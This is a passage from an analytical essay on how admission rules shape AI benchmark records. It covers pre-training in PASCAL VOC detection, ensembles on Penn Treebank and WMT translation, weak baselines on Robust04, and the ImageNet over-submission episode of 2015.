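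When Agrawal and colleagues added about 25,000 boxes from VOC 2012, their network scored 52.3% without pre-training, close to the 54.1% of the pre-trained network that had only the 2007 boxes. The extra boxes count as outside data in the 2007 contest, but the 2012 contest supplied them, so a comp3 jump on the 2012 test set may have been possible. The extra boxes would not have guaranteed one, since DetectorNet, another detector with the same network design, scored 30.5% after training from scratch on the 2012 images. It is also unclear how much Regionlets would have gained from three times as many boxes.

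*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) reports that detectors trained from scratch can often match pre-trained ones, and that pre-training matters most when detection data is scarce. *ScratchDet* (2018) reports 84.0% on VOC 2007 for a detector trained "without ImageNet" but with MS COCO, a larger detection dataset that includes all of VOC's classes. A compiler searching for detectors trained from scratch could easily mistake the 84.0% for a supplied-data result and put it on the comp3 frontier.

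### Pre-training as method or as data

R-CNN belongs in comp4 under the organisers' definition because it used ImageNet's labels, which did not come with the challenge. This classification doesn't establish whether the jump is due to that data, which is harder to determine.

The best reason to credit the method is that outside data had been available to everyone and had helped very little. No team entered comp4, the detection track that allowed outside data, in 2012. In that year's segmentation contest, where systems label every pixel, three systems from the University of Bonn competed both with and without outside data. The outside data improved their scores by 0.5, 1.4 and 1.9 points, Everingham and colleagues report. Pre-training on ImageNet improved R-CNN's score by 13.4 points, though the comparison is loose because the Bonn teams used extra segmentation labels instead of ImageNet. Girshick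 and colleagues present pre-training followed by fine-tuning as one of their two main ideas, and it is fair to call a way of using other people's labels a method.

Jitendra Malik, one of R-CNN's authors, recalls in an essay for Communications of the ACM that when Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a 2012 workshop, people in the audience argued about whether its success would extend to detection. Malik had been a sceptic himself. He says that VOC had too little training data for such large networks, and that R-CNN answered the question about detection.

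However, nobody in these comparisons trained an older detector on the ImageNet photographs. When trained only on VOC's 2007 images, R-CNN's network scored a point below Regionlets. All of its advantage on that test set therefore depended on ImageNet, and an older method might have closed some of the gap with the same data. Separating the effect of the method from that of the data would require scores for both methods with and without ImageNet, and the score for Regionlets with ImageNet is missing.

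An admission rule has to sort results consistently, but it doesn't have to divide the credit for them. To be consistent, it should count pre-training on labelled photographs from elsewhere as extra training data. Otherwise a team could move any outside data into pre-training and still claim to have used only the organisers' data.

Anyone compiling a frontier can't rely on later papers to show which results used outside data. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) lists a training set for each method, but the labels cover only detection images. It lists an R-CNN with a deeper network at 66.0% with the training set "07", although that network was also pre-trained on ImageNet. A reader who assumed that "07" was the only training data would add a 24-point jump to the comp3 frontier.

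Outside data can also include test images. Girshick and colleagues searched ImageNet for VOC's test images and found near-duplicates of 38 of the 4,952 images in the 2007 test set and 1.5% of those in the 2012 set. Comp4 forbids training on test images, so a strict reader could object, but so few images cannot explain a 13-point gain.

### Winners up to 2012

Everingham and colleagues confirm that the challenge last ran in 2012. A University of Amsterdam team won the detection contest with selective search and hand-designed features. Its 20 class scores average 40.9%. The Oxford team used an older kind of detector and had the best score in six classes. One of its members, Ross Girshick, later led the work on R-CNN.

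The challenge's record for its last four years is unusually good because every entry from 2009 to 2012 could be scored on the same 2009 images. The organisers made this possible by adding images to the test set each year without removing any. The best score rose gradually for most classes, though less clearly than in classification. In the first version of their paper, Girshick and colleagues call the end of this period a plateau, because the 2012 systems did no better than those of 2011. Part of the earlier rise may have come from the training set, which grew until 2011.

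A chart of the annual winners therefore shows slow progress and then stops a little over a year before R-CNN appeared, so it is no evidence against a break in detection. Later submissions partly fill in the missing years, because the organisers kept their evaluation server open, as they announced on *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage*. R-CNN scored 53.3% on the 2012 test, which is 12.4 points, or 30%, above the last winner. This jump appears only in a record that includes server submissions, even though the annual winners were scored on the same images with the same program.

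Scores from another contest can't fill the gap. R-CNN scored 31.4% on ImageNet's 200-class detection test from 2013. Adding that score to the VOC winners' scores would make the breakthrough look like a fall of more than nine percentage points.

### One paper, several dates

R-CNN is usually dated to November 2013, for the preprint, or June 2014, for the conference. The scores people usually quote were not in the first preprint. The table gives the scores for the versions of the paper, in per cent.

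| Version | Date | VOC 2007 | VOC 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 November 2013 | 48 | 43.5 |
| Second | 15 April 2014 | 58.5 | 53.7 |
| Fifth | 22 October 2014 | 66.0 | 53.7 |

According to the paper's list of changes, the second version brought "substantial improvements in detection performance". Girshick and colleagues had raised the learning rate for fine-tuning, included a margin of the surrounding picture with each region, and added the box adjustment. The fifth version added the deeper network. The list gives no scores for the second version, but it mentions no other improvement to the VOC detection results before the fifth, so the scores of 58.5% and 53.7% almost certainly date from April 2014.

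Most of the jump on VOC 2010 therefore came from five months of refinement. The first version beat the previous record by 3.1 points, and the second added another 10.2. At the earlier rate of 1.2 points a year, the step sizes are 2.2 and 8.1 years. Both are below the ten-year threshold when each score is dated by the version that first reported it. Using conference dates instead puts the whole 13.3-point gain in June 2014, as a single step that exceeds the threshold.

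The first version also allows a cleaner comparison of features, because an Amsterdam system used the same region proposals with hand-designed features. That system scored 35.1% on VOC 2010, so the pre-trained network added about 8 points before any of the refinements.

Someone compiling results from the archive's summary page might pair the final score with the first preprint's date, which would put the 2013 record at 53.7% instead of 43.5%. R-CNN's jump does not fall in 2012 under any version.

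## Language modelling and translation: single models and ensembles

AlexNet's official ImageNet scores came from averaged networks, but one of its networks alone would also have won. In language tasks, the year of the break depends on whether ensembles count, though in neither case is it 2012, the year AlexNet won. On the Penn Treebank, long the standard test for predicting the next word of a text, the record improved most in 2011 if ensembles count and in 2014 if they don't. In English-to-French translation, neural networks took the record from older systems in 2014 if ensembles count and in 2016 if only single models do.

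### Perplexity on the Penn Treebank

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, score models by their perplexity on a test text of K words:

perplexity = [∏ᵢ 1/P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)]^(1/K).

P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the i-th word, given the words before it. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1/100 every time would have a perplexity of 100, the same as a uniform choice among 100 words. If a text had two words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the perplexity would be √(4 × 16) = 8.

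The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits needed to encode a word using the model, so the log scale is better justified here than for image errors. A fall in perplexity from 100 to 80 saves 0.32 bits a word, as does a fall from 500 to 400.

The Penn Treebank test uses articles from the Wall Street Journal, with about 930,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. The vocabulary has 10,000 words, and an "unknown" marker replaces every other word. Mikolov and colleagues say that many researchers have used exactly these settings, which is rare in language modelling and makes the scores comparable.

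To combine several models, one takes a weighted average of their probabilities for each word w after the preceding words h:

P(w | h) = Σᵢ λᵢ Pᵢ(w | h),

where the weights λᵢ add up to 1. Mikolov and colleagues combined more than 20 recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward, with several older kinds of model. These included a table of five-word sequences and a cache that favours recently used words. The combination had a perplexity of 79.4, down from the group's earlier record of 96. Their best single network had 123.2.

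Three years later, a single network did slightly better than the whole combination. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) trained recurrent networks with dropout, which had not worked well on them before. They applied it only to the connections between layers, not to those that carry information from one word to the next. One large network reached 78.4, and averaging the predictions of 38 reached 68.7.

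### Two records with different breaks

The table gives the lowest perplexity at the end of each year. The 2012 scores come from *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model* (Mikolov and Zweig, 2012), which gave its networks a running summary of the text's topic as an extra input. The score of 107.5 comes from Pascanu and colleagues, as listed by Zaremba and colleagues.

| Admission rule | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
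|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single models | 131.3 | 123.2 | 110.3 | 107.5 | 78.4 |
| Single models and combinations | 116.6 | 79.4 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 68.7 |

The single-model record falls most in 2014, by 29.1 points. When combinations of models are included, the largest drop is 37.2 points in 2011, and the 2014 drop is only 4.2. The largest drops occur in the same two years on a log scale. In 2012, the single-model record falls by 12.9 points and the record with combinations by 6.5, both respectable but smaller than the largest drops.

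Including combinations makes the 2011 step larger, because their lead over single models grew that year from 14.7 points to 43.8. It makes the 2014 step smaller, because the lead fell from 34.6 points to 9.7. Measured against the 2010–2013 trend, the 2014 step for single models is 2.7 years on the raw scale and 3.7 on the log scale. With combinations, it is −0.7 years on the raw scale and −0.6 on the log scale.

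Zaremba and colleagues also list a single-model perplexity of 100.0 by Cheng and colleagues, but give no year for it. If it dates from 2013, the 2014 step would be 21.6 points instead of 29.1, which is still the largest.

The single-model jump of 2014 was partly single models catching up with ensembles. Zaremba and colleagues found in a separate experiment on image captions that dropout mainly produced "a single model that is as good as an ensemble". Much the same seems to have happened on the Penn Treebank, where combining more than 20 networks could already give nearly the same accuracy in 2011. A frontier limited to single models dates that accuracy three years late. The large step in the combined record can also disappear if a series starts too late, and the nine-value language-modelling series in Douglas and Verstyuk's *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025)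 appears to start in 2014.

### How old was the 2011 improvement?

The 2011 step looks very large when measured in years of earlier progress. Mikolov and colleagues mention a combination from 2002 with a perplexity of 118.4, and the 116.6 in the table dates from 2010. At that rate of 1.8 points in eight years, the drop to 79.4 would be a 164-year jump, above AI Impacts' hundred-year threshold for a large one.

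A single missing result could bring the size of the jump close to zero. In 2004 Ahmad Emami and Frederick Jelinek published a neural language model that scores 131.3 by itself. Mikolov and colleagues later averaged it with the five-word table and got 110.0. If someone had published that combination in 2004, the record would have fallen by 4.2 points a year from 2002 to 2004, and the remaining 30.6 points down to 79.4 would equal 7.3 years of progress at that rate. That drop took seven years, so the jump would be 0.3 years.

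An older paper may well report such a score, since Mikolov and colleagues say that researchers usually reported combinations of two or three models. Averaging takes little work once the models' predictions exist, so if combinations count, the record depends partly on when someone bothers to combine models.

The 2011 result depended heavily on recurrent networks as well as older models, however. The adaptive recurrent networks, which keep learning as they read the test text, reached a perplexity of 101.0 without any other kind of model. Adding the five-word table and the cache lowered this to 90.0. Adding all the other models, with fixed weights, lowered it to 83.5, and recurrent networks held almost two thirds of the total weight. Networks that adapted faster and weights that changed during the test removed the last 4.1 points.

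Mikolov and colleagues chose the fixed weights by minimising perplexity on the test set. They argue that this is not a serious flaw because the validation and test texts are very similar and a handful of weights can't fit 82,000 words very closely. The 79.4 result also raises less concern, since its changing weights depend only on words the model has already read. Even so, a combination has more settings to tune than a single member does.

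### Four versions of the old record

The best result in the 2011 paper is 79.4, but later papers give different figures for the previous record. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) gives 89.4 for the combined models, which comes from the 2011 paper but leaves out most of the older models. Zaremba and colleagues list 83.5 under "model averaging", and Mikolov and Zweig give 78.8 as the previous best. A compiler who copied the earlier record from a later paper's table could therefore be 10 points off.

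Zaremba and colleagues' table lists Mikolov and Zweig's 72.9 under a separate heading because that result combines adaptive networks with word-sequence tables. The best earlier score under plain "model averaging" is 80.6. The 38 networks improved on 80.6 by 11.9 points and on 72.9 by 4.2.

Another manually maintained table, *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), excludes methods that use statistics from the test data, such as a cache. Its best entry from before 2014 has a perplexity of 98.3. That entry averages a neural network with a 5-gram model, so it isn't a single-model record even though the table excludes caches. Zaremba and colleagues' single network has a perplexity 19.9 points lower.

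Even a result from one network can be hard to classify as single-model or ensemble. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) reports a perplexity of 73.4 as the best for a single model. The method keeps dropout on during the test and averages many predictions, each made with different parts of the network switched off. Since it trains only one network, this is similar to AlexNet's averaging over ten versions of each image, and most people compiling a frontier would probably accept it as a single-model result.

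### BLEU and the English-to-French record

Translation has no single right answer, so researchers usually measure how closely a system's output matches a human translation. The BLEU score is

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4).

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the human translation. B lowers the score if the output is too short and is otherwise 1. Higher scores are better. If the human wrote "she opened the window and left" and the system produced "she opened the window then left", five of six words match, as do three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three four-word sequences. The score is 100 × (5/6 × 3/5 × 1/2 × 1/3)^(1/4), or about 54, for a translation most readers would accept. In practice, researchers count matches over the whole test set.

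The 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) supplied an English-to-French test of 3,003 sentences. The best entry, a system by Durrani and colleagues at Edinburgh, scored 37.0 or 35.8, depending on which program scored its translations (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*). Most papers on neural translation used the program that gave 37.0, which first splits the text into words and punctuation marks.

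Mixing the two scales can create or hide a record. Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, averaged eight networks and scored 37.5 on the usual scale and 36.6 on the workshop's. Their lead over Edinburgh is 0.5 points on the usual scale and 0.8 on the workshop's. Comparing a score on one scale with a score on the other could turn that into a lead of 1.7 or a deficit of 0.4.

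Sutskever and colleagues' networks converted each English sentence into a list of numbers, then produced the French one word at a time. A single network scored 30.6, below the 33.3 of their baseline, an ordinary older system. An ensemble of two nearly matched it, and an ensemble of five scored 34.8. So even their claim to have beaten this weaker baseline holds only if ensembles count.

Luong and colleagues mainly improved the treatment of rare words. Their networks marked each unknown word with a pointer to its English source, and a dictionary then supplied the translation. This raised the score of a single network from 31.5 to 33.1 and that of an ensemble of eight from 35.6 to 37.5. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation*, reached 37.7 with a much deeper network, the first single network to beat the Edinburgh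 system. With the same treatment of unknown words, it scored 39.2, and an ensemble of three such networks scored 40.4.

The next table shows the records that follow from these papers, all on the usual scale.

| Admission rule | WMT 2014 | Late 2014 | June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any system | 37.0 | 37.5 | 40.4 |
| One network or one older system | 37.0 | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| One neural network only | none | 33.1 | 39.2 |

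Between late 2014 and June 2016, the record for single networks rose by 6.1 points and the record for any system by 2.9. Averaging several networks added 4.4 points to Luong and colleagues' result but only 1.2 to Zhou and colleagues', so the improvement looks smaller when ensembles are included. Neither gain can be expressed in years of earlier progress, because the test set was new in 2014.

The 37.5 in the "late 2014" column may have come later. Luong and colleagues first posted their preprint in October 2014, but the version with the 37.5 cites a paper it dates to 2015 as "very recent", so it must be a revision. It also lists a score of 36.9 for an ensemble trained on a third of the sentence pairs. If the October version had only that score, it fell just short of the record. When a revision leaves a preprint's score unchanged, Eckersley and Nasser use the first version's date. When a revision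 improves the score, they either use the first version's date and score or enter the versions separately. They admit they didn't check this carefully for roughly their first hundred data points.

Single models soon caught up with ensembles here as well. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, a 2017 preprint on translation, reports 40.7 for its best single run, a higher score than Zhou and colleagues had reached with three networks eleven months earlier.

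### Are the older translation systems single models?

The middle row of the table lists the Edinburgh system as one model. Zhou and colleagues describe conventional translation systems as "multiple separately tuned components", which is a reason to doubt that label. Such a system has a table of phrases and their translations, a language model that judges whether the French is fluent, and usually a component that handles word order. It chooses a translation by adding up their weighted scores, which looks much like the weighted average of language models on the Penn Treebank.

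The resemblance is superficial, because the parts of a phrase-based system do different jobs. A phrase table can't produce a fluent sentence on its own, and a French language model doesn't use the English text. By contrast, each of Luong and colleagues' eight networks could translate the whole test set. It seems reasonable to call a system an ensemble if its members can each do the complete task, and a single model otherwise. By that definition, an ordinary phrase-based system is a single model, and its score of 37.0 belongs in the middle row.

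The definition also settles some awkward Penn Treebank cases. The 2010 result of 116.6 counts as a combination because Mikolov and colleagues describe the system as a mixture of several simpler language models. Other designs remain borderline. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* discusses a rival system that sums the outputs of four "experts". The paper calls this "not unlike an ensemble", even though the system's designers built it as one network.

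The comparison between the two systems is unequal even though both are called single models. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) lists the French text available for building an older system for this task, which includes about 1.36 billion words from translated documents and 712 million words of newspaper text for the language model. Zhou and colleagues used only translated sentence pairs. Judging whether the neural method was better with equal data would therefore require another rule, as on Switchboard.

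### What ensembles cost

Other people can rebuild ensembles, so a record of what was possible at the time should include them. Mikolov and colleagues say they were interested only in accuracy and ignored how much computation their systems needed.

The usual objection to ensembles is that they gain accuracy by using more computation, so a well-funded group can set a record without a better idea. Zaremba and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this. Each time below is the training time they give for one network on one graphics card, multiplied by the number of networks.

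| Networks averaged | Perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 small, without dropout | 80.0 | 20 to 30 hours |
| 1 large | 78.4 | 1 day |
| 2 medium | 77.0 | 1 day |
| 10 medium | 72.0 | 5 days |
| 10 large | 69.5 | 10 days |
| 38 large | 68.7 | 38 days |

Computation clearly helps, but banning ensembles wouldn't remove its influence. With one day of training, two medium networks did better than one large network. The returns fall quickly. The last 28 of 38 networks lowered perplexity by only 0.8 points, so a group that could train only ten was at little disadvantage. Ten medium networks, trained in five days, were enough to beat the old record of 72.9.

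Money matters more in translation, where each network is expensive to train. Luong and colleagues trained a network for 10 to 14 days on a machine with eight graphics cards, so their eight networks may have taken 640 to 900 card-days. Few university groups could have spent that much on one result. But Zhou and colleagues' single network also took 160 to 320 card-days, at least as many as one of Luong and colleagues' networks and perhaps four times as many, though the cards may have differed in speed. Zhou and colleagues gained nothing from averaging more than three networks.

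An ensemble can take less compute to run than a single model. While translating, a system keeps several partial translations and extends the most promising ones. Sutskever and colleagues report that five networks keeping two partial translations took less compute to run than one network keeping twelve. The ensemble scored 34.5 and the single network scored 30.6.

A compiler worried about money should therefore limit the computation used to train or run a system, not the number of models in it. This is difficult because many papers don't give enough detail to work out how much computation was used. The number of models is easier to find, but it is a poor measure of computation.

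### Translation scores from 2008 and 2012

The blogger who called the 2011 speech result a discontinuity also compared the best BLEU scores in OpenMT, a translation contest run by NIST, and found no improvement between 2008 and 2012. The blogger then questioned whether neural networks had raised BLEU scores at all.

Only two of the listed language pairs have scores for both 2008 and 2012. The best Arabic-to-English score fell from about 48 to 40, and the best Chinese-to-English score rose from 30 to 32. The post gives Urdu scores only for 2008, and Dari, Farsi and Korean scores only for 2012, so it doesn't show how results for those languages changed.

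The post doesn't identify the test sets, but they probably differed, because the best Arabic score fell by eight points in four years. The best score can fall even on a fixed test if the strongest team stays away, but translation methods are unlikely to have become that much worse. Harder texts, fewer reference translations or a different scoring program would more easily explain the fall. The scoring program alone can change a score by more than a point, as it did for Edinburgh's system. To measure progress, someone would have to run systems from both years on the same sentences and score them the same way, as IBM did with its 2004 speech system.

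Both contests came before the systems of Sutskever and colleagues and Luong and colleagues, so even a matched comparison couldn't show how neural translation changed the record. At best, it could supply the earlier rate of progress that the WMT test lacks. The WMT scores are much better evidence of the effect of neural networks on BLEU, since they come from one set of sentences and, with ensembles allowed, rise from 37.0 to 40.4 in two years.

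## Document retrieval: published gains against competition runs

In translation, published systems beat the contest's best entry within a year or so. Document retrieval also had a yearly contest whose data researchers kept using, but for more than a decade very few papers beat the contest's old entries, even though most reported improvements. On Robust04, a widely used test collection from 2004, the overall record did not change in 2012, and no neural network held it until transformers arrived at the end of the decade.

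### Ranked lists and average precision

In ad hoc retrieval, a system receives a query it has not seen before and ranks a fixed collection of documents by how well they answer it. Since 1992, NIST, which also ran the speech evaluations, has organised the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly contest in this and related tasks. The organisers supply the documents and the queries, which they call topics. For each topic, a team submits a ranked list of its top 1,000 documents, according to Papers with Code's *Robust04*. NIST's assessors judge which documents are relevant, and NIST scores each set of rankings, called a run.

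Retrieval runs are usually scored by average precision (AP), which PASCAL VOC used for detection, with relevant documents in place of correct boxes. Relevant documents that a system misses add nothing to a topic's AP, and a run's score is the mean AP over all topics.

Robust04 comes from TREC's 2004 Robust track, and *BERT-QE* (2020) gives its size as 528,155 documents and 249 topics. Each topic has a title of a few words, a longer description, and a narrative that explains what counts as relevant. A system that uses all three has more information than one that uses only the title, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

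### A decade of gains without a trend

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) checked whether a decade of published gains had made search systems better. It collected scores on TREC collections from papers at two conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008). A shorter version of the survey, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), counts 87 SIGIR papers and 21 CIKM papers, 90 of which aimed mainly at better rankings. For each paper, the survey records both the improved score and the score of the baseline, which is the method the new one had to beat.

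The baselines often scored below the median of the original TREC runs, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic run. In the shorter version, all the exceptions on ad hoc collections come from three papers. Terrier, a free search engine, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, and only four results published after its 2005 release scored higher.

Gains measured from such low starting points do not necessarily accumulate. If ten papers each improve a baseline from 0.25 to 0.27, each reports a gain of 8%, but the best score is still 0.27. Armstrong and colleagues found that a paper's final score depended more on its baseline than on its year of publication. Their method could detect progress, since it showed that published scores on a web search task from TREC 2003 kept rising.

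*Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?* (2009), a poster by Armstrong and colleagues, also found no overall improvement in the median or best competition runs at TREC. TREC uses new topics each year, so the winning scores don't form a frontier by themselves. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ran five public search systems in 17 configurations on nine collections from 1994 to 2005, and compared the original runs against them. Harman and Buckley (2009), however, report that average effectiveness roughly doubled in TREC's first seven years. The periods overlap, so both findings can be right only if most of the doubling came very early or the two groups measured somewhat different things.

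Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, object that the survey's charts mix topic lengths, so a paper that used only topic titles looks poor next to a TREC run that used the whole topic. When they redrew one set of charts with titles only, papers had beaten TREC's best score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most papers had beaten it. The common reading that retrieval had not improved at all therefore goes too far, although they agree that weak baselines were widespread.

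### Neural networks on Robust04

In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise for Robust04. They examined 130 papers, almost all from 2005 to 2018, and found usable AP scores in 109, 18 of which used neural methods. They compared the scores with the best TREC run (0.333), the median TREC run that used titles only (0.258), and RM3, an older method, run with its default settings. RM3 searches once, adds distinctive words from the top documents to the query, and searches again.

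| Papers with | All 109 | 18 neural |
|---|---|---|
| a baseline below the TREC median | 36 | 8 |
| a best result below the TREC median | 25 | 4 |
| a best result below untuned RM3 | 65 | 12 |
| a best result above the best TREC run | 6 | 0 |

The best neural score was 0.3278. It appears to come from *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (2019), an early use of BERT, Google's pre-trained transformer. Yang and colleagues also tested five older neural models themselves. The best of these, a 2016 model called DRMM, scored 0.3152, higher than the scores from all but one of the neural papers in their survey. If the exception is the BERT paper, 0.3152 is the best neural score they found from before transformers. It is still below the best TREC run from 2004.

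The highest score of any kind was 0.3686, from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. They had not built a better search engine. They took the runs that teams had submitted to the 2004 contest and merged them, giving each document d the score

Σ 1/(60 + r(d)),

where r(d) is the document's rank in a run and the sum covers all the runs. A document that two runs both rank fourth gets 2/64 = 0.0313 and comes out ahead of one that they rank first and tenth, which gets 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. The best published result is therefore an ensemble of competition entries, and anyone who had the runs could have made it in 2004.

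Cormack and colleagues also put the best single run in the contest at 0.3586, but Yang and colleagues put it at 0.333. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, attributes the lower score to run pircRB04t3, from Queens College in New York, and calls it the year's highest. The "t" probably stands for "title". If so, 0.333 is the best title-only score, and 0.3586 comes from a run that used more of the topic. The merged result beats 0.333 by 0.036 but 0.3586 by only 0.010.

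### The competition and published records

The next table gives the record AP at the end of each year. The 2020 score is for monoT5, a transformer, as listed in HyperAI's *Ad Hoc Information Retrieval On Trec Robust04*.

| Admission rule | 2004 | 2009 | 2012 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC runs, titles only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| TREC runs, any part of the topic | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
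| TREC runs and published papers | 0.359 | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.388 |

None of the three records has a break around 2012, but only the third could have shown one. The first two cover a single date, because NIST held the contest on this collection only once. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2006) describes a second document set for the following year. The third record covers later work, since researchers kept publishing results on Robust04, and none of those results beat the merged runs of 2009.

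Excluding ensembles leaves more room for doubt. Besides the merged result, five papers scored above 0.333, but Yang and colleagues don't list their scores. One of those papers could have raised the single-system record for titles in 2012. But no score in the survey exceeds 0.3686, so the record can't have risen by more than 0.036, or about 11%.

### Why the gains did not add up

Lin gives an example of how a weak baseline makes a new method look good. A recent paper reported that a neural method raised AP from 0.238 to 0.272, a gain of 14%. The baseline was BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. With careful tuning, Lin got 0.253 from BM25 on the same data splits, which removes over two fifths of the gain. He got 0.299 from RM3, which is higher than the neural method's score. He suspects that researchers tune baselines less carefully than their own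 methods, since a better baseline only makes the improvement smaller.

Gains over a weak baseline may also shrink on a strong one. In its original paper, DRMM improved on BM25, raising the score from 0.255 to 0.279. When Yang and colleagues combined DRMM's scores with those of a tuned RM3, AP rose from 0.3033 to 0.3152, about half as much. The other four neural models gave no significant improvement. Two methods may rely on the same clues, leaving the second little to add. Kharazmi and colleagues likewise found that improving a weak baseline did not predict improving a strong one, and that some techniques made strong baselines worse.

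Selective comparison hid the problem. Lin says that retrieval researchers chose which competing results to list and often left out better ones, whereas language researchers customarily copy the results table from the best earlier paper and add their own. Even without this selectivity, comparison would have been difficult, because the 108 papers that Armstrong and colleagues counted used 83 variants of 11 collections.

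Weak baselines inflate reported gains but do not raise the frontier. Adding up the percentage gains from successive abstracts would show steady progress on Robust04, while tracking only the best scores would show almost none. This is a good reason to build a frontier from absolute scores, even when authors report relative improvement first.

### How a maximum overstates progress

The frontier has a bias of its own. Any test has a limited number of topics, so a system's score depends partly on which topics it happens to suit, and the top score is likely to belong to a system that was lucky as well as good. In symbols,

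E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ]),

where Xᵢ is the measured score of system i and E is the average over many possible tests.

Suppose three systems would each score 0.300 over an endless supply of topics. On a real test, each scores either 0.290 or 0.310, with equal probability and independently of the others. The best score is 0.290 only if all three are unlucky, which has a probability of 1/8. The expected best score is therefore 7/8 × 0.310 + 1/8 × 0.290 = 0.3075, although each system's long-run score is only 0.300.

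The bias grows with the number of attempts. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.010, the expected record is about 0.315 after ten attempts and 0.325 after a hundred. The same bias can hide real progress. Once the record is 0.325, a new system with a true score of 0.315 has only a 16% chance of beating it on the first try, even though its true score is 5% higher than that of all the others.

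TREC's best scores have this bias too. NIST's *Proceedings* (2004) show that at least four groups submitted ten runs each to the Robust track. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a large pool of runs will contain some lucky outliers, but they think later researchers should still have beaten those runs because they had the advantage of hindsight. On Robust04 that advantage was smaller than it sounds, because the original entrants had some hindsight too. The Queens College team describes 200 of the 249 topics as old and used them to train part of its system.

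Repeated use of one test set makes the bias worse, since researchers can try many variants and publish the one that scores best. Lin and Yang and colleagues divided the topics into training and test portions, which guards against tuning a single model on the topics used to test it. This gives less protection when a whole field has chosen its methods by their results on the same 249 topics for fifteen years.

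None of this casts doubt on AlexNet's result. AlexNet led by 9.8 points, and with sampling error as small as ImageNet's, the best of a hundred equally good entries would gain only about 0.3 points by luck.

### The ImageNet submissions of 2015

Organisers of test servers limit submissions because of this bias, but the limits work only if people keep to them. In June 2015, ImageNet's organisers announced that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit was two submissions a week, or about 48 over that period, and the team made more than 40 in five days in March.

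The organisers explained that the extra submissions could let the team pick the luckiest of several similar systems and use test results to choose which ideas to develop. They told the team that its scores were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay out of the challenge for 12 months.

Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a mistake. He later told the trade publication now called AIwire (2015) that no official rule limited the number of submissions, although the upload page stated the weekly limit. Baidu then dismissed him, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

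Luck alone could not have improved the team's score much. At an error rate of 5% on 100,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.07 points, so the best of 200 independent systems would gain about 0.2 points. The team's systems were probably similar to one another, which would make the gain smaller. Choosing ideas by their test scores could have helped more, but that gain is hard to estimate. For a frontier, it is practical to leave out the affected scores, which was possible here because the organisers had records of the submissions. Authors who score their own systems can test as often as they like, and readers rarely learn how often they did.

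### Other weaknesses of competition records

A competition record has gaps even when everyone follows the rules. Few groups enter, and the best method may belong to one that didn't. The winning result carries the date of the contest, even if the team reached it earlier. The record ends when organisers move to new data or stop running the contest, as PASCAL VOC's did, unless they keep an evaluation server open.

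Teams also build their entries to meet the contest's goals. The Robust track asked for better results on the topics that systems handled worst, and the Queens College team tried to improve its lowest-scoring quarter of topics. A team that cared only about mean AP might have made different choices. According to NIST, the most promising way to improve the poor topics was to use text from outside the collection, such as web pages. The best competition runs may therefore have benefited from outside data, which Lin's tuned RM3 did not use.

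The most useful record for Robust04 combines the 2004 competition runs with later papers, so that readers can see whether anyone improved on the high scores already reached in 2004. Published papers alone would make progress look faster, because most of them started from scores far below those of the competition runs.

### Robust04 after transformers

BERT appeared in October 2018, and two obstacles stood in the way of using it on Robust04. The documents average 43 sentences of 27 tokens (words or parts of words), more than twice what BERT can read at once, and the assessors judged whole documents instead of sentences. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes how a system called Birch got around both. Its developers trained BERT to judge relevance on other data, including tweets, then applied it to each sentence of a news article. The final score combines the original search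 engine's score with those of the best few sentences:

s = α s_d + (1 − α) Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ.

Here s_d is the original document score, sᵢ is BERT's score for the i-th best sentence, and the developers tune α and the weights wᵢ.

*Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (2019) reports that BERT beat its baselines on Robust04 by about 10% with title queries and 20% with description queries. Older systems often gain little from queries written as full sentences, but BERT can use the small linking words. Lin withdrew his criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written a year after his original essay, and said exciting progress had come within months.

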